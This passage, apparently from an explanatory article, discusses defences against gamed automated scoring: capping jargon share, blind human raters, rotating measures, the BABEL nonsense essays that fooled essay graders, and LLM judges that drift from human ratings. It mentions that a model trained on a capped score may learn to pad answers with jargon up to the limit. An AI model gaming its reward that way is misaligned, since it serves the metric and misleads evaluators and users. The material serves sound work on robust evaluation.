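A cap limits what extreme answers can gain. If the program in the example treats any jargon share above 15 percent as 15 percent and picks at random among ties, stuffed answers win only about one time in 40, and accuracy with pools of 64 rises from 52 to 78 percent. The range found in good human answers is a sensible guide for setting the cap, since See and colleagues got their best results at the human level. Another option is to send answers far outside that range to a person, which resembles what ETS did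 with its BABEL detector.

A cap does not help against a false answer that is no more technical than a true one, so correctness still needs a separate check. A model trained on the capped score may also learn to fill every answer with jargon up to the limit.

Human checks are most useful when the raters can't see the score and the developer keeps their judgments out of training and tuning. Otherwise, the ratings become another target for optimization. Raters should also judge several qualities separately. In See and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that had begun to make less sense came out ahead when judged on interest alone.

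Rotating measures makes it harder to write for any one of them only if they have different weaknesses. BABEL essays received undeservedly high scores from four grading programs, so switching among those four would not have helped. Cahill and colleagues tried a different kind of measure, which calculates how closely related in meaning all the words in an essay are on average. It separated BABEL essays from real ones almost completely on four of the five tasks, but the scores overlapped much more on the fifth.

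Keeping the measures secret is a weaker defence, and can be unfair. Perelman points out that test preparation companies learn what raises e-rater scores anyway, so secrecy mostly disadvantages students who can't afford their courses.

An LLM judge with a fixed prompt needs regular checks even if its behaviour never changes. In Zheng's data, the overall correlation between the LLM's scores and the human scores was 0.245, not far below the agreement of about 0.34 that earlier research found between human reviewers. That figure did not show that the LLM still favoured vocabulary that people had stopped rewarding. An evaluator would reveal the difference by estimating how strongly features such as jargon and length predict the judge's scores and comparing the results with recent human ratings.
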